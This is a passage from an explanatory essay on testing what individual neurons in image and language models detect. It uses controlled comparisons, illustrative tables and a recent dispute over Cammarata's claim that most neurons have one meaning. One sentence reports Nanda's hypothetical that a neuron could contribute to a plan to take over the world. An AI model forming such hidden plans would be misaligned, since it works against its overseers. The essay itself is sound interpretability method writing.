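Only the last neuron gives a positive difference in both pairs. The flip breaks the line in one pair and creates it in the other, so a neuron that responds to any recent flip in the row gives differences of opposite sign in the two pairs.

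The last move is harder to control. L1N421 activates only after a move to A4, and two different moves from one position cannot both go there. Comparing a move to A4 with another legal move would show a large difference in activation for L1N421, but also for any other neuron that detects a move to A4.

The researcher can instead measure that difference in several positions and compare the results. The next table uses invented activations. Each entry is the activation after A4 minus the activation after a control move from the same position.

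| What the neuron responds to | A4 captures B4 and C4 | B4 and C4 filled, no capture down the column | B4 empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move to A4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A move to A4 with B4 and C4 filled | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A capture of B4 and C4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The researcher can distinguish the three neurons by the changes from one column to the next, but not from the first column alone. Positions in different columns come from different games, so the researcher must match them on move index and the other nuisance variables. Comparing each move with a control move from the same position removes any part of the activation that depends only on the position, provided that this part adds to the effect of the move.

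Two legal control moves per position would allow a legal-against-legal check on the neuron. If the claimed feature is absent after both moves, the difference between the neuron's two activations shows how much its activation varies with the choice of move alone. If the effect of A4 were no larger than this difference, it would be weak evidence for any of the three descriptions.

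## Shared attributes in image and language neurons

A program can measure the length of an Othello line exactly, but it has no comparable rule for measuring the shape of a cat's face. Researchers who study image and language models have to assess many nuisance variables by eye or with another model. The resulting errors make it harder to match examples and to settle disputes about what a neuron detects.

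One such dispute concerns 4e:55, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The neurons here are units in a convolutional layer, and each produces an activation for every patch of the image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented 4e:55 as a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description, which lists cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

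Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same one because they rarely occur together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata rejected this explanation for the best-known examples, including his own. He now thinks 4e:55 responds to a V-shaped contour that cats' faces and the fronts of cars share.

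### A V shape, or cats and cars?

According to the blog thezvi, Cammarata writes that he saw the V shape almost at once when he looked again at a familiar grid of images. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes two tests he then ran.

The first test used feature visualization, in which an algorithm adjusts an image to maximize a neuron's activation. Older versions could add whiskers or fur because the training set contains so many cats and dogs. Cammarata constrained the algorithm to follow the activation paths of real photographs. The second test looked for the images that most excite and most inhibit the neuron. Pointed shapes such as fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat excited it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibited it.

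Other reports add more examples. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports no response to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples differ in how well they separate the two descriptions:

| Example | Neuron | Prediction from "cats and cars" | Prediction from "V shapes" |
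|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face, front of a car at an angle | on | on | on |
| Flames, corner of a pool table | on | off | on |
| Snail's shell | off | off | off |
| Dobermann's face | off | off | depends on the definition of a V |

The flames and the pool table are evidence against the claim that the neuron detects only cats and cars. The snail's shell doesn't help distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same result. A dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so someone could reasonably label its face V-shaped. The cat legs in the original description are similarly ambiguous, since two legs may or may not form a V. Researchers therefore need to define "V-shaped" before they measure the neuron's responses.

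According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. This leaves open whether a cat without a V shape would activate the neuron.

### Comparing shapes within each kind of object

The deciding comparison would vary the shape separately among cats, cars and other objects. The next table gives the outputs of four hypothetical neurons.

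| What the neuron responds to | V-shaped cat | Round cat | V-shaped car | Round car | V-shaped other | Round other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V shapes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cats and cars | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| V shapes, but only on cats and cars | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V shapes, with an extra response to cats and cars | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Comparing only cats and cars could not distinguish the first neuron from the third, and comparing only flames and pool tables could not distinguish the first from the fourth.

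The pictures being compared need to show objects in the same pose, because Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Turning a computer model of a car to make its front look more or less pointed would keep the paint and lighting the same but change the pose. A wedge-shaped sports car and a blunt van at the same angle would be a better pair. For cats, a researcher could compare Siamese and Persian faces, with the head in the same position and at the same size.

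InceptionV1 also sets negative sums to zero. A round shape that inhibits the neuron and a shape that has no effect can therefore both give an activation of zero, so a test of inhibition has to use the sum before this step.

Errors in judging shape are a larger problem. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for a V shape and 0 for a round one, regardless of the object. If 80% of cat and car pictures are V-shaped and 30% of other pictures are, cats and cars have a mean activation 0.50 higher. Matching on shape should remove this false difference. But suppose the person who labels the shapes is wrong about 20% of the V-shaped pictures and 20% of the round ones:

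| Shape according to the label | Cats and cars that are really V-shaped | Other objects that are really V-shaped | False difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped | 94% | 63% | 0.31 |
| Round | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |

The average false difference, weighted by the number of cat and car pictures, is 0.34, so about two-thirds of the original gap remains after matching. More pictures would not reduce this false difference. A majority vote among three labelers who make independent errors would lower the error rate to about 10% and the false difference to 0.21. The people labeling the shapes should not see the activations, because they might then find a V in any picture that activates the neuron.

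### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture.

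The objection matters because Cammarata allows a neuron's meaning to branch. In a process he calls recursive generalization, one language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step has a plausible link to the one before, but a person could probably construct such a chain between almost any two phrases. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in most of the sets for randomly chosen directions in BERT.

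As a control, researchers could mix inputs from different neurons and ask people to find a chain connecting them. If people succeeded as often as with inputs from a single neuron, the chains would be poor evidence of a common meaning. Cammarata's observations of neurons during training are stronger evidence because they can show whether the proposed steps occurred and in what order.

The definition also affects the reported share of neurons with one meaning. Suppose that in a sample of 100 neurons, 40 respond to one narrow concept, 45 to a concept and its offshoots, and 15 to unrelated things. The share is then 40% under a strict definition and 85% under a loose one.

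A neuron's "poles" are the positive and negative ends of its activations. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He acknowledges that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

According to the Hindustan Times article, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could in 2023 interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from the change in tools and criteria.

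In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. Instead of starting from concepts, they group a neuron's activations by the earlier neurons that cause them and the later neurons that use them. Most neurons they studied in a newer Qwen model had only one such group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. This criterion relies less on finding a word that covers every input, although a researcher still has to decide when two groups are different.

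Nanda also doubts that anyone can be sure they know everything a neuron does. In his example from the Hindustan Times article, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Comparing V-shaped and round objects would not rule this out, because it tests only what activates the neuron.

### The " an" neuron

Text is easier to edit than photographs, so a researcher can often change one word and leave the rest the same. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, used this method to study how GPT-2 Large, an early language model, predicts whether "a" or "an" comes next. Their two prompts described picking fruit from a tree. The next word should be "an" if it is an apple tree and "a" if it is a lemon tree.

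They copied activations from one prompt's run into the other's and measured the change in the model's prediction. One neuron had a large effect on the prediction of " an" (the space is part of the token). Since the prompts were otherwise the same, differences in sentence structure or position could not explain the result. But the pair left several possible descriptions of what activates the neuron, which more pairs could separate:

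| Expected noun in the two prompts | Difference for an apple neuron | Difference for a neuron that detects a vowel letter ahead | Difference for an " an" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, lemon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange, lemon | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hour, minute | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform, jacket | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Hour" starts with a consonant letter but takes "an", while "uniform" starts with a vowel letter but takes "a". The last two pairs therefore separate spelling from the choice of article.

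Miller and Neo also ran the model on a large sample of ordinary text, where the neuron's activation correlated with the prediction of " an". Such a sample covers contexts that researchers would not have thought to write and shows how often a rule fails, but it does not hold other variables constant. If " an" were more common in encyclopedia articles, the activation of a neuron that responded to their style would also correlate with the prediction of " an". A researcher can combine the two methods by drawing sentences at random from the sample and changing only the noun in each.

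Miller and Neo found separate evidence in the neuron's output weights, which point in nearly the same direction as the model's vector for " an". A positive activation therefore directly raises that token's score.

### Inputs that share a next word or a hidden spelling

The attribute that two inputs share is sometimes the word that comes next. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose apparently unrelated activations often came just before "boat". His tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

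Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a similar example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when it activates does not mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once. This result concerns outputs, so neurons could still activate on many unrelated inputs.

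Small changes to the prompts would test whether the "John" neuron depends on the name or on the two subjects:

| Answer that the prompt calls for | "John" neuron | Neuron for Gospels and password crackers |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the fourth Gospel (John) | on | on |
| Author of the third Gospel (Luke) | off | on |
| First name of President Kennedy (John) | on | off |

The first two prompts need to differ only in the words "fourth" and "third". The Kennedy prompt has the same role as the pool table in the dispute over 4e:55, because it has the proposed common feature but belongs to neither original group.

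Another of Cammarata's examples needs a more careful control. He found a neuron in a large language model that activated mostly on "pr" but also on strings in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. When he decoded the strings, they contained words with "pr". The neuron may detect "pr" even in encoded text, or it may only respond to the characters "cHJ", which begin the Base64 encoding of any text that starts with "pr" and another lowercase letter.

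Adding a space before the word changes the code without removing "pr":

| Text before encoding | Base64 | Neuron that detects "pr" through the code | Neuron that detects "cHJ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "print" | cHJpbnQ= | on | on |
| " print" | IHByaW50 | on | off |
| "flint" | ZmxpbnQ= | off | off |

The first and third strings have the same length and the same last five characters, so together they control for any general response to Base64. Only the second string distinguishes between the two explanations.

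### Testing written descriptions

OpenAI's 2023 project used GPT-4 to write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested these descriptions in two ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. In the observational test, they checked whether a neuron activates on all texts that mention the described concept, and on no others. A description such as "years" fails if the neuron stays inactive on some years or activates on other numbers.

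The interventional test measures whether the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the concept, copies the neuron's activation from one run to the other, and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. Even the descriptions that GPT-4's scoring method rated highest had high error rates in the first test and little or no causal effect in the second.

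Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote the paper, is also among the critics of the new essay. He considers it little more than a hunch, according to a report from newsroomamerica.com (2026).

Tigges and colleagues have since reported better results for descriptions written by AI agents that can run experiments on a neuron. Given a description, another model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's activations word by word. When the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted these estimates, they undid 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired.

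Random text is an easy control, though. Suppose that a neuron responds only to Colorado but its description is "US states", and that 2% of random texts mention a state. In a test with 50 texts about Colorado and 50 random ones, about 99 predictions based on the description would be correct. If the random texts were replaced with copies of the Colorado texts in which "Colorado" was changed to "Utah", only 50 would be correct, which would show that the description is too broad.

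Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to "tornado". Both words end in "ado", so a researcher could test whether the spelling matters by replacing "tornado" with "avocado" in suitable sentences. Replacing it with "hurricane" would test whether the neuron responds to storms more generally.

The 73% figure applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each input raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. This is a reason to test strong activations first, but the 2.9% is an average, so weak activations could still have a large effect on a few unusual texts.

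They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Such a text may contain several attributes from the description, including some that don't affect the activation. Changing one attribute at a time, while keeping the rest of the text the same, would show which ones the activation depends on.
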